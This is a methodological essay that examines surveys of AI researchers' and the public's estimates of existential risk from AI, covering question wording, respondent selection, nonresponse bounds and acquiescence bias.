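Field randomly gave each respondent one of four texts. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, didn't mention AGI or existential risk and served as the baseline. After reading, respondents were slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the four texts had similar effects.

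Field takes this resistance as support for the view that experts hold robust and coherent world views. That is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that sceptics mainly lack information, and the experiment was too small to support either conclusion. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. If ratings before and after the reading had a correlation of 0.7, the difference between one warning and the baseline would have had to be about 0.8 points on the five-point scale for the experiment to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. That is nearly half the gap between academics and safety researchers on "overstated", which is a lot to expect from less than five minutes of reading. If a warning had moved a quarter of its readers by a full point and left the rest unchanged, the experiment would have had about a one-in-seven chance of detecting the effect.

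Opinions did change during a longer event, though the change may not have been caused by it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of an hour-long talk and discussion at Harvard, where Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction. They matched the before and after answers of 89 people. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, as one would expect if they had arrived without a settled view.

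There was no control group, though, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel pressure to agree with him. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The median answer was already in the 40–60% range before the talk, and among this audience, familiarity with the arguments had no significant relation to the estimates. This fits the idea that interest in the risk leads people to read about it, since those who thought the risk negligible mostly did not attend.

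The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study are the best evidence that informed people can stay unconvinced. They spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the concerned group, and could summarise the other side's arguments well, yet their median estimate barely moved. But most of them were superforecasters, and the institute had chosen them because they were sceptical. An academic who first saw the term "instrumental convergence" in Field's questionnaire might be much easier to persuade.

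## Two surveys read as showing that researchers are not worried

Field asked his respondents about catastrophic risk. People have concluded from two other surveys that AI researchers are not worried about it, although neither included a question about how likely a catastrophe is. In the 2016 survey, senior researchers said when they expected superintelligence to arrive. In the 2024 survey, thousands of researchers named the one thing about AI that worried them most.

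### A question about dates

In March 2016, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows on behalf of Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. The AAAI names fellows for sustained contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. The survey's only question, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, was when "we will achieve" superintelligence, defined in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's words as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Eighty fellows (41%) answered.

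| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni presented the result that September in MIT Technology Review, under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He argued that anything more than 25 years away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon". On that reading, the 92.5% who chose one of the last two answers do not see a threat. The news site Inverse cited the dates as a reason not to worry.

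The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, whose warning Field later used in his experiment, replied in November 2016 with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat to humanity. Russell had taken part in the poll and ticked "more than 25 years". Bostrom, whose book on the dangers of superintelligence had provoked Etzioni's article, also thought that experts' typical forecasts put too little weight on late dates. On Etzioni's reading, two of the best-known people warning about superintelligence would therefore count as seeing no threat. Dafoe and Russell added that, by the same logic, we should ignore climate change.

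Other people were concerned even though they expected human-level AI to come late. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two writers who wanted more work on the risk said they expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tend to. They wanted to start early because they thought making such systems safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination.

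A respondent's credence in a catastrophe from superintelligence is the probability that superintelligence ever arrives, multiplied by the probability that it then causes a catastrophe. Suppose a fellow is 80% sure that superintelligence will arrive, expects it in about 50 years, and thinks it would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Her credence is 8%, and she ticks "more than 25 years". A colleague who expects it at the same time but puts the chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000 ticks the same box.

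The answer "never" is more informative. Someone who rules out superintelligence must also rule out a catastrophe caused by it, though not one caused by simpler systems. But the fellows gave only their best guess, so one might tick "never" while thinking there was a 40% chance of being wrong. If everyone who chose "never" put the chance of superintelligence below 50%, and the other 75% of fellows could believe anything about the danger, the mean credence in that danger could be anywhere from zero to 87.5%. That range is wider than any of those for the NLP survey.

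Expecting superintelligence late is probably weak evidence of a lower credence in catastrophe overall, since people who expect more time to prepare may also expect the preparations to go better. It is stronger evidence of a low credence in catastrophe soon. A fellow who expected superintelligence to take centuries, as one told Etzioni ("Centuries most likely. But not never"), can't have given much weight to the possibility that it would cause a catastrophe by 2041, though someone whose best guess was 2045 could have.

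The poll does show that in spring 2016 very few of the fellows who answered thought superintelligence would most likely arrive within 25 years. That would have been a good reply to a claim that most experts thought superintelligence was imminent, but Dafoe and Russell point out that Bostrom's book made no such claim.

Dafoe and Russell's own use of survey data also needs some care. They cite a survey by Bostrom of the 100 most cited AI researchers, in which more than half of the respondents gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". That question is closer to the right one, but the 15% figure combines a disappointing outcome with a catastrophe. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which offered outcomes with the same names, "on balance bad" accounted for two thirds of the combined average. Dafoe and Russell also remark that Etzioni could just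 as easily have written that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. That would have been a mistake too, because a respondent who thought it only 60% likely would still have picked a date.

In a short response, Etzioni apologised for quoting a fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He wrote that all three agreed that claims about AI risk should be assessed using data, and that his article had offered unique data. He did not defend inferring a small risk from a distant date.

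### A question about the greatest worry

The survey from University College London (UCL) is far larger. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3% of AI researchers "prioritise existential risks". Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding of the answers, drew a stronger conclusion in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which is subtitled "Our survey suggests not".

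The team collected AI papers posted on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, found 165,226 authors, and emailed a random 99,516 of them in June and July 2024. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 people in the analysis are 4.3% of those invited. About three quarters worked in universities or research organisations.

Of these, 3,718 wrote an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the answers by hand after software that groups texts by topic proved unhelpful. One researcher drew up 65 categories from a tenth of the answers. After discussion, the team settled on 51 and assigned each answer to as many as three of them. Some of the results are below.

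| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Training data | 1.1% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The 3.4% comes to about 126 people. How small it looks depends partly on how finely the team divided the answers. The shares for five related topics about advanced or unsafe AI (alignment and control, existential risk, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment) add up to 12%, but some answers fall into more than one category. O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of four categories about the use of AI, while the separate shares for those categories add up to 26.8%. If the five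 topics overlap to a similar degree, about 11% of answers mentioned at least one of them, slightly more than mentioned malicious use, the largest single category.

That doesn't make loss of control the researchers' main worry, since merging "misuse" with "malicious use" would produce a group nearly twice as large. Not everyone in the five categories feared a disaster, either. One answer under "advanced AI" only called AGI "the most interesting one". But 3.4% is a poor count of the people whose greatest worry involves AI getting out of control, and Karanam acknowledges that a larger group mentioned control or alignment. And someone who most fears that terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen might appear under "malicious use", however many deaths they have in mind.

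### Why the greatest worry is not a probability

The UCL question asks respondents to name only their greatest worry, so it measures what they prioritize and what comes readily to mind. Nobody would name extinction if every researcher gave it a 10% chance but worried more about a harm that is already happening, and everyone would name it if they all gave it a 0.1% chance and had no other worries. The share of people who name extinction therefore sets no bounds on the average credence, whereas an agree/disagree item sets loose ones once the threshold is known.

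Other answers in the same survey show that many researchers can be concerned about a problem that few written answers mention. A large majority of the researchers agreed that they worried about AI harming some members of the public more than others, but only 3.8% of the written answers mentioned inequality. More than 65% wanted some restriction on the use of public text and images to train AI, but only 1.1% of the written answers were about training data.

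People can also worry little about an event they consider fairly likely. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies, mostly of American adults. The average estimate of the chance of nuclear war in respondents' lifetimes was one in three in a Pittsburgh survey and one in two in a Chicago survey. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor, yet the typical adult seldom worried about it. When researchers asked directly what emotions nuclear war brought to mind, the typical person reported fear, terror and worry. Most people (77%) also supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons.

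Fiske concludes that people thought nuclear war was unlikely on balance. The two city averages may also be too high, since some people say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. Even so, if someone had asked these Americans for their greatest worry and inferred from the answers that they thought the chance of nuclear war was negligible or didn't care about arms control, both inferences would probably have been wrong.

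Naming another worry is still some evidence of a lower credence. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about one in ten researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance. Suppose the same was true of the UCL respondents, and that existential risk was the greatest worry of 30% of this group and 0.5% of everyone else. Then

(10% × 30%) + (90% × 0.5%) = 3.45%

would name it, which is almost exactly the UCL figure. Among the people who named something else, about 7% would still have a credence of 25% or more, compared with 10% of the whole sample. The 30% and 0.5% are invented, but they show that the UCL result doesn't contradict AI Impacts' numbers. Katja Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that AI researchers commonly seem to express more concern about issues other than extinction.

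The comparison also raises doubts about taking the high probabilities at face value. A person who sincerely gave human extinction a 25% chance might be expected to name it as their greatest worry. If most such people don't, they may resemble Fiske's Americans, who gave a disaster a substantial chance without dwelling on it, or they may not have meant the 25% very seriously. The UCL data can't show which explanation is right, because the team did not ask for a probability.

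O'Donovan and colleagues go beyond priorities when they infer that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", a term from an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rather than potential superintelligence. But 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. The survey left AGI undefined, so some of the 51% may have had something modest in mind. Still, it is hard to infer that they all see AI as a technology like any other just because they named fraud or job losses as their greatest worry.

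### The case for asking an open question

The UCL team had good reasons for choosing an open question. They argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Thomas Dietterich makes the related objection that such questions presuppose the danger. With an open question, respondents have to bring up the danger themselves.

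Research on surveys gives this some support. The economists Ferrario and Stantcheva warn in *Eliciting People's First-Order Concerns* that multiple-choice questions can prompt people to pick answers they would not have thought of, and can leave out answers that matter to them. In *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, Geer (1991) tested experimentally whether answers to open-ended questions reflect the concerns that matter to people, and found that on balance they do. That is a reason to trust the UCL results as a record of what was on researchers' minds.

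The complaint about hidden diversity of opinion applies more to newspaper reports of a median than to the surveys themselves. AI Impacts published the full distribution of answers, and they vary enormously.

Still, written answers include worries that few survey designers would have listed, such as the move of leading research out of universities. They also show what respondents are picturing, which AI Impacts' percentages leave unclear.

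The most useful answers for interpreting disagreement are those in which people say outright what they reject. One respondent was worried about how people use "way more 'stupid' AI" and added that they were not worried about a superintelligent AI going rogue. We learn something about this person's view of extinction that we can't learn from a colleague who simply wrote "bias". O'Donovan and colleagues don't report how many answers contained an explicit rejection, but someone could count them. The nearest category in the published table is "hype". It was more common than existential risk, and 10% of those who did not think AGI inevitable mentioned it, compared with 2% of those who did.

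The open question makes its own assumption, that the respondent is worried. Only 1.4% replied that nothing worried them, although 87% of the researchers thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. Evidently, many people who are optimistic about AI named a worry because they were asked for one. Some of the 126 who wrote about existential risk may be among them, so the 3.4% doesn't measure serious concern either.

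### Prompted and unprompted answers from the public

A British study gives a rough idea of how much a prompt matters, though it surveyed the public rather than AI researchers. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, about a week after the UCL survey closed, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. An AI model sorted the answers, and staff checked them by hand. After weighting the sample to match the population, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

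The polling company YouGov had asked the British public a similar question in 2023, but let people choose up to three causes from a list. About 17% chose AI or robots. Nearly everyone in the Rethink Priorities study named three causes, while YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen about two on average. This should have made every cause less common in the YouGov poll. Climate change was indeed less common there, at 38%, but AI was almost twice as common as in the Rethink Priorities study.

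Rethink Priorities suggests two explanations. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until they see it on a list, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, and seeing it on the list reassures them that it is an acceptable answer. The polls were also a year apart, so opinion may have changed between them.

American surveys that asked about AI directly show much more apparent concern.

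| What people had to do | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| List three likely causes of extinction | British public, 2024 | 9% named AI |
| Choose up to three from a list | British public, 2023 | About 17% chose AI or robots |
| Agree or disagree that "AI is likely to cause human extinction" | US public, 2023 | 47.9% agreed |
| Give the probability that AI causes extinction by 2100 | US public | Median about 15% |

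*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reported the 47.9%. The 15% is the median from an earlier study by Rethink Priorities, in which the most common answer was about 1%. Differences between the countries may explain part of the gap between the British and American results. The two American figures are also hard to reconcile. With a median of 15%, one would not expect nearly half the public to call extinction "likely", unless many people use that word for chances well below one half or tend to agree with whatever statement they see.

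A similar gap between prompted and unprompted answers could exist among AI researchers, but its size is unknown. Most of them will have heard that AI might cause extinction, so seeing it on a list would tell them little new. They may have more reason than the public to worry about looking silly, since some of their colleagues attribute such talk to hype. The UCL question also allowed only one worry, whereas the British public could name three causes, so the 3.4% excludes any researcher who ranked extinction second.

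## How the choice of respondents changes the result

The probability that experts give to an AI catastrophe also depends on which experts a survey asks. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent the same questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. The highest group average for the probability of catastrophe was four times the lowest.

### One questionnaire, four groups

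The questionnaire included an early version of the five-outcome question that AI Impacts later used. The question was about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and its worst outcome was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Answers | Response rate | Mean for existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 24% |
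| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 6% |

All four groups saw the same wording within about seven months, so the differences must come mainly from who was in each group and which of them replied. With fewer than 30 people in each of the last two groups, the gap between 6% and 8% is too small to distinguish from chance. The gap between 24% and 8% is probably real, since it would be about three standard errors if the answers varied as much as those to AI Impacts' broadest extinction question in 2023.

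Müller and Bostrom also report a mean of 18% across all respondents. That figure depends heavily on each group's response rate, because people from the AGI conferences made up 20% of those invited but 42% of those who replied. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would give about 12%.

The philosophy group gave existential catastrophe more than twice the probability that the most cited authors did, though the two groups expected powerful AI at about the same time. Their median dates for a 50% chance of such machines were 2048 and 2050, and many in the philosophy group were critical of claims about easy progress in AI. Earlier timelines might explain some of the AGI group's greater worry, since its median date was 2040, but they probably explain little of the philosophy group's. Müller or Bostrom had also organised or hosted the conferences that the AGI and philosophy groups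 attended, so both groups may have contained more people who shared Müller's and Bostrom's interests.

### The same conferences in different years

Differences between groups are easier to judge if we know how much answers vary between surveys of the same group. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues put the five-outcome question in 2019 to authors from NeurIPS and ICML, the conferences that AI Impacts had surveyed in 2016. The 373 people who answered it gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 5% in 2016. If everyone considered a probability of 5% or more serious, at least half of the 2016 respondents would have called the risk serious, but at most half of the 2019 respondents would have.

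Zhang and colleagues gave most respondents a new definition of human-level AI, which required machines to do only "almost all" economically relevant tasks. They also recontacted people from the 2016 survey and showed them the old definition. The two groups' overall views of AI's impact did not differ significantly, so the new definition probably doesn't explain the lower median.

The mean doubled from 7% in 2019 to 14% in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, although both surveys drew respondents from the same conferences. In 2023, AI Impacts added four more conferences and journals, and the mean fell to 9%. The added venues do not seem to have caused the fall, because Grace and colleagues found that the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 survey had very similar opinions to the full sample.

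The means from technical researchers, including the most cited authors and the Greek association, are all between 6% and 14%. The means from the two 2012 conference groups are higher. The result therefore seems to depend less on which technical researchers a survey asks than on whether it asks technical researchers or people who attend events about the future of AI.

None of these surveys set out to recruit authors from AI ethics conferences. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, made this complaint about the 2023 survey to Scientific American. Including researchers from that field might lower the estimated probability of extinction but raise the share of respondents who agree that AI will do serious harm.

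### A lecture audience and a group of safety leaders

The audience at the 2026 Harvard talk about AI and extinction gave much higher estimates than AI researchers had. Kestin and Soares adapted their question from AI Impacts' broadest question about extinction or disempowerment, but their survey differed from AI Impacts' in much more than who answered.

| | AI authors | Harvard audience before the talk |
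|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | In the 40–60% range |
| Mean | 16.2% | 50.5%, from the midpoints of the ranges |
| Date | October 2023 | March 2026 |
| Added assumption | None | AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention" |
| Response format | Any number | One of seven ranges |
| How people came to answer | Email invitation, with $50 for taking part | Chose to attend a talk on AI and extinction |

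The added assumption could have a large effect. Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 20% if companies proceed unimpeded and 2% if governments step in, and thinks the two scenarios are equally likely. With the same beliefs, she would answer 11% in the AI Impacts survey and 20% in the Harvard survey.

The answer ranges may also have pushed estimates up. Four of the seven covered probabilities of 40% or more, while a single range covered everything below 5% and was labelled "very unlikely or impossible". The median fell in the middle range, "roughly a coin flip", which is a natural choice for someone with no idea of the probability.

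AI also advanced considerably between the two surveys, and AI researchers might give higher answers now too. Kestin and Soares list all of these differences. Because the surveys differed in several ways at once, nobody can say how much of the gap is due to the audience. A split-ballot experiment, in which a random half of the audience answered AI Impacts' original version of the question, could have shown how much the question mattered.

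Another question gives better evidence that the audience was unusually concerned. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In earlier polls with exactly the same wording, 70% of US voters agreed in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. The polls were still taken at different times, and the statement measures people's priorities rather than how probable they think extinction is.

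Occupation seems to have mattered little. The 25 audience members who studied or worked at a university did not differ significantly from the other 64 on any measure. But the study could have missed a moderate difference with so few people.

The Harvard figure looks even stranger beside a survey from February 2026, a month before the talk, in which people invited to a summit on existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The lecture audience thus gave a higher median than people who lead organisations or research on the danger. The audience was probably not that much more worried, so the wording and format probably explain part of its high estimate. The 2100 deadline may also have lowered the safety leaders' answers, although their question covered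 every cause of extinction, not just AI.

The safety leaders were much more concerned than AI researchers. Their lowest answer was 5%, the same as the AI authors' median in 2023. Three quarters of the safety leaders gave about 14% or more, so if they all counted a probability of 10% or more as serious, at least 75% would agree that the risk is serious. When AI Impacts asked AI authors about the next 100 years, only 41% gave at least 10%.

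Several commenters on the summit survey objected to how the organisers selected respondents. One argued that the invitees already shared much the same outlook and represented only part of the thinking about AI safety. Another pointed out that people who expect AGI to be far away are less likely to become safety leaders, and that those who worry about present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend. According to the published summary, the sample does lean towards people who had already decided that these risks deserve attention.

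The safety leaders also disagreed about what they were estimating. One would not count an outcome as disempowerment if human preferences kept a major influence on the future. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Reading the 25% as the chance that everybody dies therefore overstates how likely some of them think extinction is.

Asking only people who have thought hard about the subject doesn't avoid the selection problem. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. Here too, people may have read about the subject because they were already worried. Grace and colleagues also state in their preprint that 71% of those who had thought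 more gave an extremely bad outcome a chance above 10%. That is hard to reconcile with the 5% median they report for the same group on the same question.

### What nonresponse could hide

The people who answer a survey may differ from those who were asked and did not, which causes nonresponse bias. It is possible to work out how large this error could be. Suppose that a share *r* of the people invited respond, and that a share *A* of these agree with a statement. Those who agreed make up *r*·*A* of everyone invited. If no nonrespondent would have agreed, that is the total. If all of them would have, we must add 1 − *r*. Hence

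*r*·*A* ≤ share of everyone invited who would agree ≤ *r*·*A* + (1 − *r*).

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 15% of the people invited responded, and 38% of those respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If none of the nonrespondents would have given that answer, the share among everyone invited would be 15% × 38%, or about 6%. If all of them would have, the share would be 85 percentage points higher, or about 91%.

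The other surveys have similarly wide bounds. For the NLP survey, which recruited many people through Twitter, the table treats every eligible author as invited.

| Survey and result | Response rate | Share of respondents | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI fellows, 2016: superintelligence more than 25 years away or never | 41% | 92.5% | 38% | 97% |
| AI Impacts, 2023: at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome | 15% | 38% | 6% | 91% |
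| Field: catastrophic risks are overstated | 10% | 43% | 4% | 94% |
| NLP researchers, 2022: catastrophe is plausible | 5% | 36% | 2% | 97% |

This uncertainty is in addition to the earlier bounds on the average credence, and a larger sample with the same response rate would not reduce it.

Statisticians have long found such bounds too cautious to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran applied the idea to surveys in 1953 but abandoned it for that reason. A less extreme approach is to make some assumptions about the people who did not respond. *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) extends the method to cases where pollsters can assume limits on nonrespondents' views.

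Suppose that the share of nonrespondents who would give at least a 10% chance is within ten percentage points of the respondents' 38%. It then lies between 28% and 48%, and the share of everyone invited lies between

(15% × 38%) + (85% × 28%) = 29.5%

and

(15% × 38%) + (85% × 48%) = 46.5%.

The assumption narrows the range from 6–91% to about 30–47%. Even at 47%, most of the people invited would put the chance below 10%.

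Whether ten points is reasonable depends on how much people's opinions affect their decision to respond. The true share would be 30% if people who give at least a 10% chance were about one and a half times as likely to respond as everyone else, and only 17% if they were three times as likely.

Readers debated this in the comments on AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 survey. One critic noted that some medical journals expect response rates above 60%, and thought a survey on such a loaded subject was especially open to bias. Another reader replied that a threefold difference in response rates was implausible because the invitation described the survey as being about progress in AI. Even between groups such as academics and industry researchers, response rates differed by a factor of only about 1.5. Ten points is therefore a fair working assumption, but it could be wrong if people's opinions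 about AI risk affect participation more than their jobs do.

### What researchers know about the people who did not answer

Some people refuse because of their opinions. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Thomas Dietterich later declined AI Impacts' survey for similar reasons. Müller and Bostrom wrote again to 28 randomly chosen nonrespondents and pressed them to answer, but only three did. Those three did not give unusually late dates for human-level AI, which is some evidence against the idea that sceptics were less likely to respond. But three people are far too few to settle the question, and the comparison did not cover how dangerous they thought AI would be.

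AI Impacts could compare many more people because it looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. Grace and colleagues report that people in industry were 61% as likely to respond as invited researchers overall. The figure was 66% for women, 69% for people with at least 1,000 citations and 84% for people in Asia. Mitchell, who ignored her own invitation, suspected that junior researchers would be more likely to answer, and the result for citations fits her suspicion.

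These gaps bias the result only if the groups also hold different opinions. Academics and people in industry both gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers. Even if the share of women giving at least a 10% chance were 20 points lower than the share of men, equal response rates would lower the 38% by less than one point. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10%, so more answers from Asia would probably raise the estimate.

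The comparison can't detect differences in opinion between people with the same recorded characteristics. Two male academics with the same number of citations may differ greatly in how interested they are in the future of AI, and the more interested one is more likely to spend 16 minutes on a survey about it.

AI Impacts' FAQ gives some evidence on whether people's views about AI risk affected who took part. The invitation mentioned neither risk nor extinction, although it linked to earlier surveys. In 2022, Grace tried invitations with the names and logos of different organisations, including one known for its concern about AI risk, and saw no systematic effect on response rates. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

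The survey's answers also limit how much AI safety researchers could have inflated the result. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, about 31% of the remaining respondents did too.

Sceptics who refuse to take part could also skew the result. In 2024, AI Impacts invited nonrespondents to explain why they had declined. Only twelve did, and two of them said they feared consequences of such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Grace suggests that opinions might account for about 10% of refusals. If all those people would have put the risk below 10%, and the other nonrespondents resembled the respondents, the 38% would fall to about 35%.

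Grace accepts that nonresponse bias is hard to eliminate, and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the extra respondents give different answers. The increase may have to be large, because according to the discussion under the AI Impacts announcement, the team offered $100 in 2022 and if anything fewer people responded.

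## Experiments on statements, probability words and "don't know" options

No published survey of AI researchers appears to have randomly varied the form of an agree/disagree statement about catastrophe. AI Impacts randomised its wording, but only for questions that asked for probabilities or years. The best causal evidence on how a statement's form affects answers comes from surveys about doctors, immigration, taxes and conspiracy theories, nearly all of which sampled the general public.

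Recent experiments on AI do not directly test how the form of a question affects answers about risk. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) asks members of the public about loss of human control, among other topics, but it tests the effect of the language in texts they read beforehand, not the form of the question. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* compared two question formats among AI researchers, but on a topic other than risk. Some researchers guessed the probability that their colleagues and the public would give for AI with subjective experience by a set date, and others guessed the year each group would name. Researchers expected the public to give a higher probability than their colleagues (53% against 44% on average) and an earlier year (a median of 2040 against about 2050). Comparisons between groups can evidently hold across formats even when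 the answers themselves are hard to compare.

### Statements and direct questions

A survey can ask people how good their health is instead of asking whether they agree that it is excellent. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) tested which format works better through four experiments in the European Social Survey, which usually interviews a random sample of 1,500 to 2,000 people per country. Respondents answered three questions on a topic, and about an hour later random subgroups answered them again in different formats.

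Saris and colleagues compared the answers to estimate how much of the variation came from people's opinions, how much from their habits in using a format, and how much from random error. They call the share that came from opinions the question's "quality". The table gives the average quality across countries for one question from each experiment.

| Topic | Countries | Statement | Direct question |
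|---|---|---|---|
| Whether doctors discuss treatment with patients | 14 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| How varied the respondent's work is | 10 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Admitting immigrants of other ethnic groups | 23 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Whether immigration is bad for the economy | 23 | 0.44 | 0.76 |

Adding answer options lowered the statements' quality. For the statement about the economy, quality fell from 0.44 with five options to 0.27 with seven and 0.21 with eleven.

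The comparison is sometimes unfair to the statements. The direct question about ethnic groups asked how many immigrants the country should admit, while the statement said that it should admit "more". Someone who thinks current policy is generous and is happy with it could answer "many" and still disagree with "more". The gap was smallest for the questions about work, which matched the statements more closely.

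Direct questions also failed when people didn't know the answer. When respondents were asked how often doctors keep the whole truth from patients, the quality of their answers was only 0.21, compared with 0.48 for one version of the statement. Saris and colleagues think patients can't tell what their doctors withhold. A question about AI catastrophe this century may well be closer to that one than to a question about the respondent's own job.

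Errors of this kind make a minority look larger than it is. Suppose opinions and errors both follow a bell curve and half the variation in answers reflects opinion. If 36% agree, as in the NLP survey, only about 31% would have agreed without the errors. The distortion is worse for rarer views, since a view held by 10% would appear to be held by 18%. AI researchers probably make fewer errors than the average European, but respondents to the NLP survey had very little time for each answer.

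Habits in using a scale also create links between unrelated answers. From the averages for two of the statements about admitting immigrants, two completely unrelated opinions would have a correlation of

√(0.74 × 0.92 × 0.35 × 0.45) ≈ 0.33,

where 0.74 and 0.92 are the shares of variation that are not random error, and 0.35 and 0.45 are the parts of those shares that come from habit. Field treated two beliefs about AI as linked at a correlation of 0.25. The 0.33 is probably too high for his survey, partly because of the trouble with "more". A general habit of agreeing would also have tied all nine of his statements together, whereas he found two clusters. Still, some of the weaker links within each cluster could come from the format.

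People can also disagree with a statement either because it is too strong or because it is too weak. Saris and colleagues point out that a person who is always happy might disagree with "I am generally a happy person" because it is too weak. A researcher who considers catastrophe nearly certain could reject "plausible" for the same reason, though presumably few would. "Strongly" is ambiguous too, since some people use it to express an extreme position and others to express how sure they are. A researcher might strongly disagree because she is very sure that the chance of catastrophe is 8% and thinks that is too low to be "plausible". An analyst would probably assume she puts the chance near zero.

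### Acquiescence and reversed statements

Researchers measure acquiescence by randomly splitting a sample in two and showing the halves opposite versions of a statement. If nobody agreed out of habit, the share who agreed that "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" would equal the share who disagreed that he did not.

Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, compared original and reversed wordings of 53 questions in six surveys in the United States and China. The original wording produced the higher estimate of belief in 52 of them. One of the largest gaps concerned a true event, the FBI director alerting Congress to new Hillary Clinton emails in October 2016. When the statement said that he had done so, 64% agreed, but only 22% rejected the opposite statement. Gaps were generally larger in China, perhaps because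 many of the statements were about American politics and respondents had never come across them.

The average gap depends heavily on who answers. In August 2025, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein repeated Hill and Roberts's American experiment with 2,193 people on the original platform and 3,036 on a better one (*Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, 2026). The gap was about 12 percentage points on the original platform and 5 on the better one. They attribute most of the difference to careless and fraudulent respondents.

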